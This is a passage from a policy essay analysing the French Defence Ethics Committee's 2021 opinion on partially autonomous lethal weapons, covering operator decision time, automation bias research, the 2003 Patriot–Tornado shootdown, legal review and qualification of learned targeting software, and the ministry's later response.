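The officer has less time than this, because the defending weapon also has to reach its target. Suppose an interceptor averages one kilometre per second and must hit the missile at least five kilometres away. The Mach 5 missile reaches that point after about 15 seconds, and the interceptor takes five seconds to get there. That leaves about ten seconds for the radar to establish a track, the software to classify it, and a person to read the display, understand it and decide. For the slower missile, the same calculation leaves 78 seconds.

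The drones are slow, but their number makes it difficult to judge them one by one. The base commander's orders allow the swarm to fire only at drones within one kilometre of the fence, a distance they cross in 33 seconds. If the duty officer had to approve each shot inside that zone, he would have less than two seconds for each. Even if he started judging the drones as soon as they appeared, he would have only five seconds for each, provided he did nothing else.

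He could also approve firing on all twenty drones in one decision. A minute and a half is probably enough to see that a swarm is attacking, but not to notice that one of the drones belongs to a television crew. Giving him a veto instead of a power of approval doesn't add any time, and it means that the weapon fires if he fails to decide, whereas a weapon that needs his approval would hold fire.

Detecting the drones earlier would help more than training the officer to work faster. Spotting them at six kilometres would double the time he has to respond, but no amount of practice will make him twice as fast at understanding an unfamiliar situation.

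### How people perform when automation fails

Experiments support the Committee's worry about attention. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it missed about four in ten, even though the correct information was in front of them, while those without an aid missed hardly any. Many aid users also followed its wrong advice when it contradicted other instruments they knew to be accurate. The participants weren't soldiers and nobody's life was at stake, so the exact rates don't carry over to a missile battery.

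Research on cars gives an idea of how long people take to resume control from automation. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton put 26 drivers in a simulator at motorway speed and asked them to take over, sometimes while they were reading. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and the slowest took longer than the whole flight of the Mach 5 missile. They were under no time pressure, and people move faster in an emergency. But a driver only has to understand the road ahead, while an air-defence officer must work out what an object is and whether he may lawfully destroy it.

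In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an artificial intelligence. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew a lot. The result suggests that a short introduction to autonomous weapons could leave soldiers more trusting of them than no introduction would, but it doesn't prove this, because Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public and did not test a training course.

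### A shot that the crew approved

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, received no answer from the Tornado's identification equipment and fired in self-defence.

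The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). That is more than three times as long as the Mach 5 missile would allow. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

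Several of the causes arose well before that minute. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The aircraft's identification equipment was not working. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. That training used generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms.

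Unlike the crew of a Phalanx gun, the Patriot crew made a decision about this particular target, but they still shot down the Tornado. The inquiry covers a single case and can't show how often crews stop a mistaken shot, since the shots they prevent rarely lead to a published inquiry. But it is good evidence that a person who approves a shot has not necessarily judged the target independently.

### Approval at machine tempo

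*Frankreich* (2021), a short note from the German anti-militarist organisation Informationsstelle Militarisierung, raised this objection soon after the opinion appeared. It complains that the French committee seems to want autonomous systems to take over nearly everything as long as a human makes the final decision, and adds that the speed and the volume of material prevent that person from deciding competently.

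This misdescribes the opinion, because the Committee does not require a human to make the final decision to fire. But the criticism does apply to guideline G7, which requires an officer to approve a new employment framework even in an emergency. If the duty officer has four seconds to approve an attack on the truck, he will probably approve what the screen recommends. Investigators would then know who approved the attack, but no one would have judged whether the truck's driver should be attacked.

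The problem is more acute in the Comité d'éthique de la défense's 2025 opinion on artificial intelligence, which covers decision support. In paragraph 57, the Committee asks for tools robust enough to propose reliable *solutions réflexes*, or reflex solutions, when decisions must be made quickly and the decision-maker is cognitively overloaded. An overloaded commander would find it hard to reject a bad proposal. Yet the Committee insists, in paragraphs 67 and 68, that he may legitimately doubt the machine's results and decide differently. Under paragraph 69, he is to make the checks he needs "when possible", but such checks often won't be possible during a saturation attack.

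The Committee says that forces must be able to automate tasks to keep up with such attacks, and its sixth recommendation asks for systems whose level of automation commanders can vary with the circumstances. In an amendment on the Assemblée nationale's website, deputies from the left-wing group La France insoumise call this advice ambiguous and describe it as a shift in the Committee's position. The shift is smaller than they suggest, because the 2021 opinion already let command set the degree of control for each weapon and context. Their unease is still reasonable, because a commander is most likely to increase automation when his staff are overloaded and least able to notice the weapon's mistakes.

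### What command can settle before the shot

The 2021 opinion offers a better way to deal with the shortage of time, which is to make the important judgements before the final seconds, when setting the limits in the employment framework. An officer who has an afternoon to draw a no-fire zone around a village can look at maps, ask about the school and consult a lawyer. He can't do any of these in five seconds. Tighter limits might also have saved the Tornado. The board of inquiry thought the Patriot's criteria should have reflected the threat Iraq was known to pose.

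Early limits rely on foresight, though, so they cannot deal with a light aircraft whose lost pilot wanders into the zone after the commander has signed the order. In such cases the supervisor still matters, and so does the information he can see. In paragraph 132, the Defence Ethics Committee says that soldiers need relevant information to follow the mission, understand it and predict the system's intended states. The committee is right to include prediction, because an officer who can see which object each drone will attack next has a chance to prevent a mistake. If he can see only where the drones are now, he learns of the mistake after it has happened.

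Machine learning makes such a display harder to build. The Committee notes in paragraph 86 that the correlations these algorithms calculate are mostly meaningless to a human, so their results can be hard to explain. The software can display that it will attack object fourteen, but may not be able to display a reason that an officer could check. Even if it could, the officer would not have time to read twenty explanations in 100 seconds.

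Guideline G4 calls for a systematic assessment, during a weapon's research, design, development and use, of the risks to human control and of whether it is acceptable to assign the use of force to a machine. The French version adds *distanciation*, the soldier's growing distance from the operation. Neither the French nor the English version specifies what should follow from a bad result. An assessor could record that the supervisor has no realistic chance of intervening and still let the programme continue.

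G4 would be stronger if each assessment compared the time the situation allows with the time trained operators, including slow ones, take in trials. If operators need longer than the situation allows, the designers should not count them as a safeguard for that function and would have to find another, such as a smaller zone, fewer drones per supervisor, or a rule that the weapon holds fire on anything that might have a crew. The Committee moved in this direction in 2025, when it called for ergonomic studies under real conditions of use, including degraded ones, that take account of fatigue, stress and skill. It did not propose a time standard.

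### What training can repair

The Defence Ethics Committee devotes five guidelines to training. It calls for continuous preparation of everyone from strategic leaders to operators (G21), and asks that this training keep pace with the growing complexity of the weapons and cover their risks and limits (G22). It also wants designers, researchers, engineers and diplomats to learn about the risks (G23), and every level of command to be taught about these technologies, starting with initial military training (G24). G25 concerns public authorities.

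Training can teach operators how a system fails. A crew that has studied how the classifier mistakes a descending aircraft for a missile has a reason to wait before firing, and waiting would probably have prevented the loss of the Tornado. Exercises can include false alarms and planted faults, so that operators see the machine make mistakes before they rely on it in combat. In 2025 the Committee recommended that soldiers learn to detect when an AI function is degraded, corrupted or inadequate, and to take back control. It also wanted them to keep practising basic skills so that they can fight without AI, which should reduce the loss of confidence it had feared in 2021.

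Attitudes may be harder to change. Soldiers learn from what their superiors reward, and a crew that hears one lecture on scepticism and then spends months in timed drills will learn to fire quickly. The Patriot crew was fully trained, according to the British inquiry, but part of the problem was what the training had taught them. G22 should therefore have recommended exercises in which the correct action is to do nothing, and that instructors score that choice as highly as a successful interception.

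Training cannot give an officer more time before a missile arrives, or information that the screen does not show. If the ten seconds left by the Mach 5 missile are too few for a competent officer, even an excellent officer could not intervene in time. Training also cannot keep a person alert through an uneventful eight-hour night; that depends on rosters and staffing.

More training is likely to help most when people have time to decide, so G25 matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. The English version proposes to "inform public authorities" of the ethical issues in using PALWS. The French version is more specific and refers to *les autorités politiques*, the political leaders who may be tempted to send a weapon because it puts no soldier at risk. They usually have days to decide whether to send it.

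## Legal review, risk analysis and technical qualification

The Defence Ethics Committee aims most of its design guidelines at the years before a weapon enters service, because by the time soldiers begin training on it, its designers have settled much of what those soldiers will be able to see, change and stop. The Ministère des armées' *Instruction n° 1618/ARM/CAB sur le déroulement des opérations d'armement* (2019) had already divided France's procedure for buying weapons into preparation, realisation and use.

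To see where the guidelines apply, suppose the army wants to buy an armed sentry tower for an ammunition depot. The tower has a camera, a radar and a machine gun, and it monitors a strip of ground 300 metres deep outside the fence. Its software distinguishes people from animals, assesses whether a person is armed and attacking, and can open fire.

### The requirement and its risks

The purchase starts with a military need. The joint defence staff works with the DGA, the ministry's procurement agency, to identify the functions that would meet this need, and illustrates them with operational scenarios. If the minister decides to launch the project, a staff officer and a DGA official jointly lead the team that runs it.

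During preparation, the team analyses what each function contributes and describes the main risks. The Ministère des armées lists these as schedule, technical and industrial risks, and risks from cooperation with other countries. This list clearly covers the late delivery of a tower, but it less clearly covers a guard who stops watching the screen because the tower has not yet been wrong.

Guidelines G12 and G16 address this gap. G12 calls for risk analyses based on French constitutional and military ethical principles. G16 calls for the team to have a method suited to the planned level of autonomy from the first statement of the requirement. In paragraph 123, the Defence Ethics Committee names four risks to include: soldiers' distance from the action, weaker human control, the acceptability of assigning the use of force to a machine, and loss of sovereign control over the weapon's use.

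Starting the ethical analysis early matters because the wording of a requirement can settle the ethical question before anyone considers it. If the army asks for a way to keep intruders from the fence, the team can still consider searchlights, a loudspeaker and more guards, but if it asks for a tower that engages intruders automatically, the team can only analyse how the tower should shoot. The Committee doesn't supply a method for the analysis, and principles such as honour and dignity will be hard to turn into one.

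### Who conducts the legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires France to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. According to the Ministère des armées, this review is systematic. It takes place during the preparation phase, when the team checks both the weapon and its rules of use against France's international commitments.

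The public texts are vague about who conducts the legal review. A footnote in the 2019 instruction refers to "the relevant ministerial instruction" without giving its title or number, and neither the footnote nor the Committee's opinion names a reviewing office. A likely candidate is the ministry's Legal Affairs Directorate, whose Law of Armed Conflict Office helped produce the French Ministry for Armed Forces' *Manual of the Law of Military Operations* (2022), but this is a guess based on that office's expertise. It would be useful to know who the reviewers report to, because a lawyer who reports to the people trying to deliver the tower on time is in a weaker position than one who doesn't.

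*Armes nouvelles* (2001), an ICRC legal fact sheet, tells states to review new weapons against the rules on the conduct of hostilities as well as bans on particular weapons. No treaty bans machine guns, so reviewers of the tower would mainly have to decide whether the army could use it while distinguishing attackers from civilians. The ICRC also thinks states should review weapons meant for export, although Article 36 doesn't expressly require this. This matters for France, which includes appeal to foreign buyers in its criteria for comparing designs. The tower might be lawful beside a fenced depot but be sold to a customer who wants to use it beside a refugee route.

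Timing is also a difficulty, because during preparation the tower is only a design and the lawyer can review only what its designers promise. The Committee wants a review *de bout en bout* ("end to end") when critical functions have decision-making autonomy, according to the French text by the Comité d'éthique de la défense. The English version translates this as "complete", which loses the sense that the lawyers should come back once trials have shown what the weapon does. In G15, the Committee calls for review methods adapted to such weapons but leaves the ministry to devise them.

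It is also unclear what happens if the lawyers object. Their conclusion is called an *avis*, or opinion, and the instruction's criteria for entry into service don't include a favourable one. Those criteria are only examples, though, so the omission is weak evidence that a favourable opinion isn't required.

### Which answers would rule out the sentry

Appendix 5 of the Defence Ethics Committee's opinion lists questions for the legal review, including several about stopping a weapon. The Committee wrote them to illustrate points that need attention and did not set criteria for passing the review. The verdicts in this table are therefore based on the Committee's other guidelines, humanitarian law and the circumstances of the depot.

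| Question | An acceptable answer | An answer that should rule the tower out |
|---|---|---|
| How reversible is the mission, and until which stage can command cancel it? | A guard can stop the gun at any time, even during a burst | Nobody can intervene once the software has chosen a target |
| What does the system do when it is uncertain about the target or about harm to others? | It holds fire, lights up the strip and calls a guard | It fires if the person ignores a warning |
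| How does it behave if communication breaks down? | It keeps watching but locks the gun | It keeps firing under its last orders |
| Does it need procedures for a degraded mode, such as the loss of a sensor? | Yes; it stops firing if it loses the camera | No; it goes on identifying attackers by radar alone |

The tower's designers can't cite lack of time to justify a gun that nobody can stop, because a person needs 200 seconds to cross the strip walking at 1.5 metres per second and 60 seconds running at 5 metres per second. With such a gun, command would also be unable to use its power under G5 to cancel the mission. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.

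The Protocol treats a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Someone who doesn't respond to a loudspeaker may be deaf or may not speak French, so the lack of a response doesn't remove the doubt. Somebody also has to decide how much uncertainty is too much. If the software fires whenever it is at least 90 per cent confident that a person is attacking, up to one in ten of the people it shoots may be harmless, assuming its confidence scores are accurate.

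The verdict on lost communication, which is to lock the gun, is stricter than the joint staff's rule, which would let the tower continue with its last orders. But locking the gun has little downside, because soldiers a few hundred metres away can take over the shooting.

The Committee's only question about degraded mode is whether the system should have procedures for it. The tower needs them, because a radar can show that somebody is approaching in fog but can't reliably show whether he is carrying a rifle or a spade.

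The Committee doesn't say which answers a weapon needs to pass, so two reviewers could answer every question about the same tower, and one could approve it while the other refused. There is a decent argument for not setting required answers, because a gun that defends a ship against missiles can't wait for a guard. But the Committee could have required a few specific answers for every weapon that fires at people, or at least made a named official sign the answers and give reasons.

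### From trials to entry into service

In the realisation phase, the manufacturer develops the tower and compiles a file of evidence that it works. The DGA may take charge of producing the evidence, for example if the manufacturer lacks the equipment or skill. The DGA then declares the tower qualified and fixes the approved configuration. The army runs any further trials it needs, and its chief of staff decides on entry into service, taking into account whether the whole system works, the doctrine is valid and soldiers have been trained.

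Much of guideline G13 is therefore existing practice. It calls for technical validation of performance and operational validation of use and doctrine. The Committee adds that both should apply its ethical principles and continue throughout the weapon's life.

However, qualification shows only that a product meets its requirements. If nobody wrote a requirement about shepherds, a tower that mistakes their sticks for rifles could still qualify. This is another reason G16 starts with the requirement.

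Under G18, critical functions with decision-making autonomy must go through a clear qualification process that allows control over the use of force and investigation after an incident. To investigate a shooting by the tower, experts would need the sensor recordings, the software version, the score the software gave the target and the orders in force. They would have these only if the designers had built in a recorder, and a qualification test is a good time to check that it works. The Committee doesn't list what a weapon must record.

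The ordinary procedure also has shortcuts. For products the ministry buys off the shelf, a check against regulatory requirements replaces qualification, although the armed forces may request tests of certain critical aspects of performance if they give reasons. A tower bought ready-made could avoid the scrutiny that one designed in France would receive. G16 expressly covers off-the-shelf equipment and software, and G18 makes no exception for them, so the ministry would have to change this rule to follow the Committee. The chief of the defence staff can also authorise an exceptional fast-track purchase to meet an urgent operational need. None of the design guidelines mentions urgent purchases, although the pressure to skip tests is probably greatest there.

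### Weighing impact against supervision

No agency can test every function exhaustively. In paragraph 140, the Defence Ethics Committee describes a proposal to consider a function's potential impact together with its level of supervision. AI-based functions need the most extensive qualification when their impact is high and their supervision is low.

For the tower, software that only steers the camera would need fairly modest tests. Software that labels a person as an attacker has a very high impact, so how much testing it needs depends on supervision. Some labelling errors are tolerable if a guard examines each case before the gun fires, but almost none are if the label itself triggers the gun.

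This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but it is easy to misapply. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was also supervising a classification, and a designer who rated that supervision as high would have tested the classifier too lightly. The ministry should measure supervision in trials by planting errors and counting how many the operators catch.

Supervision can also change after the tests, for example if the depot's commander decides that the guards no longer need to confirm each shot. The classifier would then have a different role from the one the DGA qualified it for. Either the tests should assume the lowest level of supervision that doctrine allows, or reducing supervision below the tested level should count as a change in the field of employment under G18.

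The French electronics and defence group Thales (2024) describes a similar approach, matching the design and qualification of AI systems to their criticality, autonomy and capacity to adapt. This is a supplier's account of its own work. The capacity to adapt is a useful addition, because a function that changes after testing is riskier than a fixed one with the same impact and supervision.

### Qualifying what a machine has learned

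Qualification requires a specification, which is hard to write for software that uses machine learning. An engineer can specify that the gun must never point below a certain angle, but nobody can specify in pixels what an attacker looks like. This is why the designers train the software on examples instead.

Trials give only statistical evidence about such a function. If the tower correctly judges 1,000 harmless people in independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, it would make about four mistakes a week if 200 harmless people approached each day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 trials without error, in conditions like those at the depot. If the manufacturer then retrained the software, the results would be for a version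 no longer in use.

The way the Ministère des armées buys software adds to the difficulty. Suppliers normally commit to delivering a product that meets its specification. For software, the ministry allows contracts for services that gradually approach a need nobody could fully specify at the start. Such contracts work well enough for a logistics program, but testers need a fixed standard when they test a weapon.

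In paragraph 140, the committee also asks for interpretability, auditability and a "guarantee" of results. The French word for "auditability", *contrôlabilité*, could also mean that people can control the function. Trials can't strictly guarantee results, but designers can get closer to a guarantee by surrounding the learned function with simple safeguards, such as a mechanical stop that keeps the gun from turning towards the road. Engineers can test the stop in an afternoon, and it works regardless of the classifier's output.

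The ministry had begun to write guidance on these problems. In the French version of G20, the Comité d'éthique de la défense asks it to *maintenir à l'état de l'art* (keep at the state of the art) its documentation on specifying and qualifying AI in weapons, which implies that such documentation existed in 2021. The Committee's preference for off-line learning seems to come from this documentation. But the Committee gives no title for the documents and reproduces none of their tests, so readers of its opinion cannot judge how demanding the documents are or whether anyone has updated them. A DGA circular of 20 December 2024 covers a related subject, the agency's technical authority over the safety of people and property in the systems it buys, including during their use, but it is not a standard for testing learned functions.

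Under G20, everyone who designs or builds a weapon should also adopt the guidance. This matters for the tower because a subcontractor may train its classifier and would need to know the tests before choosing the training images.

### National control of the software

Under G19, France should pay particular attention to keeping national control over the technology in a weapon's critical functions, including its design, production and maintenance. The Defence Ethics Committee justifies this mainly by the country's strategic autonomy, but national control also affects whether anyone can stop the weapon. If only a foreign supplier can read the tower's code, the DGA has to take the supplier's word that the stop command overrides the classifier. After a shooting, investigators would also have to rely on that supplier for information about its own product.

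The French wording leaves some latitude, since it calls for vigilance about the *level* of sovereign control, not for control of everything. A stricter demand would be hard to make, because the 2019 instruction favours cooperative programmes, especially European ones, and the Committee expects to benefit from partners' work on trustworthy technology.

Having the code wouldn't be enough for a learned function, because engineers also need the training data and the skill and means to retrain the software. In paragraph 145, the Committee warns that the sophistication of these weapons may cause project managers, procurement officials and operators to lose expertise and control.

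### Changes and incidents in service

Under G14, experience with partially autonomous weapons should reach technical and legal authorities as well as operational units. The most valuable reports from the depot might concern shots that the guards prevented. If guards override the tower three times in a month because it has mistaken farm workers for attackers, nobody is hurt and no inquiry follows, but the DGA and the lawyers have good reason to re-examine the classifier.

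A weapon may need a new legal review after it enters service. The Committee quotes a rule (paragraph 128) that requires one when replacing obsolete parts or adding innovations changes the weapon's functions in a way that "could challenge the previous legality opinion". An update that let the tower fire at vehicles would plainly require a new review.

This rule is harder to apply to retraining. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the classifier on winter images so that it works in snow. The classifier may now treat people in heavy coats differently, but a project manager could honestly report that no function has changed. The ministry tracks changes to the approved configuration, which gives it a chance to catch this. It should repeat a fixed set of tests after every retraining and send the results to the lawyers if the tower's decisions about people have shifted.

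If the tower kills a farm worker anyway, the armed forces' existing rules for accidents involving weapons in service would apply. In a footnote, the Committee calls these rules "a robust framework", apparently meaning the État-major des armées' *Instruction interarmées relative aux procédures à appliquer par les autorités militaires* (2013). When a shell explodes in the barrel, investigators can examine the fragments, but after a wrongful shooting the tower may be undamaged and working exactly as it did in its trials. Retraining or an automatic update could erase the software version that was running when it fired, so preventing any change to the software should be the first step after such a shooting.

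## What the ministry did with the opinion

The Defence Ethics Committee could recommend legal reviews, trials and emergency deactivation, but only the ministry could require them. The ministry could adopt the Committee's vocabulary, turn the guidelines into binding rules for soldiers and engineers, or write them into the specifications of the weapons it buys. It did adopt one of the Committee's terms, which was the easiest of these steps.

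### The minister's first answer

At first, according to the trade publication ActuIA, the ministry promised only to study the opinion carefully before giving its views on the use of partially autonomous weapons. The minister, Florence Parly, was to comment once her departments had absorbed the conclusions. In the meantime the ministry condemned "any desire to develop, use or export" fully autonomous weapons (LAWS), which it described as able to change their rules for using lethal force beyond the framework initially set.

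That description includes only the first half of the Committee's definition, so it also rules out a drone that loosens its own rules of engagement but can fire only after an officer has assessed the situation. The opinion would not count such a drone as a LAWS. The ministry was probably just shortening the definition for the press, but its first public wording was, if anything, stricter than the Committee's.

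On 10 May 2021, eleven days after the date on the opinion, Armed Forces Minister Florence Parly spoke about military AI at the Creil air base (*Discours de Florence Parly, ministre des Armées, sur l'intelligence artificielle de défense*, 2021). She said that France would always say no to "killer robots" and that it refused to entrust a life-or-death decision to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. She added that the Committee's conclusions supported positions France had held for years, and named three principles for military AI: respect for international law, sufficient human control and the permanent responsibility of command.

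This was the comment the ministry had promised only in a narrow sense, because it concerned LAWS, which France had already renounced. Parly didn't take up any of the 25 guidelines, mention ways of stopping a weapon, or use the term SALIA, the French abbreviation for partially autonomous lethal weapons (PALWS). The ministry had said it would give its views on the use of these systems, but on that subject she offered only the word "sufficient", without saying how much control would be enough. When Jeangène Vilmer presented the opinion to American readers on 2 June, he quoted the passage about killer robots as the minister's position.

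Elsewhere in the speech, Parly gave a reason why sufficient control might be hard to keep. She described V-MAX, a French hypersonic glider designed to fly at 6,000 to 7,000 kilometres an hour. With only a few dozen minutes to make a decision on which thousands of lives depend, she argued, even the greatest human intelligence struggles, so commanders will need AI to work through the possible responses. The Committee had made the same argument about speed, but followed it with several pages on supervisors who react too late or trust the machine too much, problems Parly did not go on to discuss.

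She also called the Committee a compass. She said that because an independent body studies the ethical questions, the ministry can free up research and explore everything AI offers without crossing the red lines it has drawn. This is a fair use of the Committee's work, since the Committee had asked for research to continue. But her description makes the opinion sound mainly like permission to go ahead, when most of the 25 guidelines place conditions on doing so.

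Parly said that the ministry had recently sent manufacturers the second version of its guide to specifying and qualifying systems that contain AI. The guide is presumably the documentation that G20 asks the ministry to keep current. The revision must have begun before the opinion appeared, because engineers can hardly have rewritten a technical guide in eleven days.

### How the new term spread

Jeangène Vilmer called the PALWS category a terminological innovation in French, "especially in a ministerial document". He claimed novelty only for the French term, since the United States had already distinguished autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons in 2012. The Committee gave French officials a convenient pair of abbreviations, SALA for the weapons France rejects and SALIA for those it may accept.

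FMES's infographic *Systèmes autonomes sur le théâtre de combat aéroterrestre* (2025) presents the Committee's distinction between fully autonomous weapons and partially autonomous ones (SALIA) under the heading "French doctrine". The armed forces ministry used the same distinction on 3 March 2026 in its reply to *Risques liés à l'usage de l'IA dans les systèmes militaires*, a written parliamentary question from the conservative deputy Michèle Tabarot. She had asked what the government would do to promote international rules on military AI. The ministry replied that France supports prohibiting fully autonomous systems and regulating the development and use of SALIA. It cited the Committee's opinions of 2021 and 2025 as part of the thinking behind this position.

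The ministry adopted the Committee's vocabulary but added a qualification. It wants to prohibit fully autonomous systems "whose compatibility with international law could not be guaranteed", in a literal translation. That clause could describe all fully autonomous systems, in which case the ministry agrees with principle P3, or only some of them, in which case a fully autonomous weapon with good enough guarantees would not be banned. The Committee could not accept the second reading, because its arguments from command and from the Constitution hold however well a weapon complies with the law. Given what the ministry said in 2021, it probably meant the first, though a country that wanted such weapons would prefer the second.

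The ministry also referred to the 2021 text as an opinion "on SALA", an understandable shorthand, although most of the text is about partially autonomous weapons, the category that France intends to use.

As the two terms spread, people drew the line between them in different places. FMES describes SALA as able to take lethal decisions without human intervention, and SALIA as systems in which human intervention remains essential. The swarm guarding the base fires without anyone approving each shot. The Committee classes it as a SALIA, but a reader of the infographic might well take it for a SALA.

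The National Assembly's European affairs committee debated the same distinction on 17 June 2026, when it examined a draft resolution in favour of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Pierre Pribetich, the deputy who had proposed the resolution, also wrote the report on it, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes* (2026). He writes there that France may accept SALIA when the final decision to engage remains a human prerogative, which is a stricter test than the Ethics Committee's. In the debate he used the term more loosely than the Ethics Committee had, giving a remotely guided missile as an example of a SALIA, although a missile that steers towards a target somebody has chosen needs little or no decision-making autonomy. Aurélien Saintoul, a deputy from La France insoumise, went further than either statement, saying that French doctrine guarantees a "human in the loop"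 for every weapon system in the French forces. A human in the loop takes part directly in the decision, whereas the Ethics Committee had asked for human command, which can be exercised hours before a shot.

Constance Le Grip, a deputy from President Macron's party, added the distinction to the draft resolution through an amendment. The deputies had started from a definition they attributed to the group of government experts in Geneva, under which an autonomous weapon can select and engage a target without a human user intervening in those tasks. Le Grip's amendment added that this definition doesn't cover SALIA, which it described as systems with autonomous functions under human control, "in accordance with" the distinction in the 2021 opinion.

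The base's swarm falls under both halves of the resulting sentence. The first half includes it because it selects and engages drones without a user intervening, but the second excludes it because it does so within limits that an officer set. Whether the sentence covers the swarm therefore depends on the meaning of "under human control", which the deputies did not define in the resolution.

Pribetich supported the amendment, although his report calls the French criterion excessively formal and easy to get round. He worries that states will build weapons that stay just below a treaty's threshold, while keeping the ability to switch them quickly to greater autonomy in wartime. He compares this, with reservations, to states that stop just short of building a nuclear weapon. The Committee recognised part of this danger when it wrote in P5 that the distinction can't depend on proper use alone.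 But if a software update can add the missing autonomy, even a safeguard in the design may not last long, and an inspector who examined the weapon in peacetime would find nothing wrong with it.

### Rules that bind the forces

An opinion does not bind soldiers as an order or doctrine does. The most revealing document on this point is a withdrawn amendment. The original draft of the resolution invited European institutions to draw up a doctrine on autonomy in weapons, and Le Grip's amendment would have deleted that paragraph. Le Grip and her co-signatories argue, in the explanation that Pribetich reprints, that doctrine on the use of weapons is a matter of national sovereignty and that France already has a structured doctrinal framework, "formalised" by the Committee's two opinions.

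Treating the opinions as doctrine gives them a status that the committee, which only advises the minister, never had. If they are the doctrine, it does not oblige engineers to fit a stop device or officers to set an employment framework. If the doctrine is set out elsewhere, Le Grip would probably have cited it, but her amendment cites no ministerial order, instruction or joint doctrine. Such a text may still exist, since she may not have needed it for an argument about the European Union's powers.

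The European affairs committee settled on a different paragraph, drafted by the deputy Pribetich, calling for a "public and transparent clarification" of France's position on integrating autonomy into lethal weapons. In his explanation, Pribetich accepts that France has a doctrine based notably on the Ethics Committee's work, but thinks that setting it out publicly would make the national debate clearer and France more credible abroad. He had interviewed the head of the ministry's office for the law of armed conflict, among others, and still asked for clarification, so he presumably had not found the public position clear.

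Such a resolution expresses an opinion to the government but does not bind it. The request is still useful evidence because deputies made it more than five years after the Committee produced its definitions and guidelines.

*Bataille informationnelle et perception des robots de guerre*, an École de guerre économique report on public opinion and military robots, comes to a similar view. It calls the doctrine France defends abroad ambiguous and recommends making the difference between SALA and SALIA clearer, so that others stop taking it for strategic vagueness. It also treats the ambiguity as a diplomatic resource, which would explain why a government might be slow to give it up. This is the school's interpretation, and it has no special access to the ministry's reasons.

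The ministry has issued at least one instruction on AI since 2021. The English version of the Defence Ethics Committee's later *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies by the French Armed Forces* describes an instruction of 18 January 2024 that sets out a "Ministerial Strategy for Artificial Intelligence" for every service, directorate and department. Sébastien Lecornu, then the minister, presented the strategy on 8 March 2024. An instruction can bind the ministry's staff, so it would be a suitable place for a rule on human control. The Committee says the instruction aims to accelerate the use of AI in defence, but doesn't say whether it adopted any of the 2021 guidelines.

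The ministry followed the strategy by creating the Ministerial Agency for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (AMIAD) on 1 May 2024. According to the Committee, AMIAD exists to guarantee "sovereign control" over AI technologies. Control here means independence from foreign suppliers, which was the concern of guideline G19. This independence doesn't ensure that an officer can stop a weapon, because a weapon that runs entirely on French software trained on French data can still lack a working stop command.

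The Committee refers to binding practice in one area, the legal review of weapons. It writes that France has established procedures for these reviews at each stage of procurement, and quotes its own 2021 rule on when a change to a weapon in service calls for a new one. But the ministry already had such reviews before 2021, and the Committee had taken the rule from existing practice. The passage therefore confirms that the procedures continued but does not show that the opinion changed them.

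The Defence Ethics Committee's first opinion, on augmented soldiers, seems to have a counterpart in ministerial doctrine. In 2025 the Committee wrote that any use of AI to augment soldiers would have to respect human dignity and the soldiers' health "in line with the Ministry's doctrine in this area". But on autonomy in weapons, it referred readers to its own 2021 opinion.

### What the published descriptions of equipment show

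The Committee's opinion on AI also gives examples of equipment, several of which AMIAD showed at Eurosatory 2024, an arms fair near Paris. The one closest to combat is DeMAIA, which helps the crew of a Griffon armoured vehicle keep watch. Six cameras send more images into the vehicle than the crew can easily follow. The software detects people and equipment up to three kilometres away, even at the edge of a wood, and marks them on the screen with a red rectangle that the crew can follow in real time.

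DeMAIA does not fire, so it would have counted as decision support and fallen outside the 2021 opinion, including guideline G17 on stopping a weapon. The crew can stop relying on it by looking at the images themselves, but there is a risk that they won't. Like the students in the flight simulations, a crew that has learned to look for red rectangles may overlook a man who isn't marked with one. The Committee's description does not cover how often the software misses somebody or how the crew would notice that it had begun to fail.

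The Defence Ethics Committee groups the possible military uses of AI under headings that allow for more than assistance. They include "targeting support, or even targeting", combat decision support "or even combat decision-making", and robots and swarms on land, in the air, at sea and in space. For robots and swarms, the Committee gives the example of software that proposes routes through hostile territory, ways of countering threats and a division of tasks among vehicles. The Committee was illustrating uses, so it is not surprising that it left out how an operator would interrupt them, but these examples are not evidence that the ministry has applied G17 to a weapon.

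Proof that the ministry had applied guideline G17 would have to be more specific, such as a published army requirement that an armed robot stop within two seconds of an order, or a procurement agency report on a trial in which operators tried to recall a munition under jamming. Because G17 is conditional, a statement that the ministry had considered a deactivation device for a particular weapon and rejected it, with reasons, would also be proof.

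The manufacturers' views are further, though weak, evidence that the ministry did not already give them exact requirements on human control. Pribetich, who heard the scientific director of Thales, told his colleagues that companies also want more precise rules. They would have less reason to ask for these if they already had exact requirements. But they may have been thinking mainly of a treaty, since a French company that has to fit expensive safeguards would like its foreign competitors to do the same.

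### What the later opinions changed

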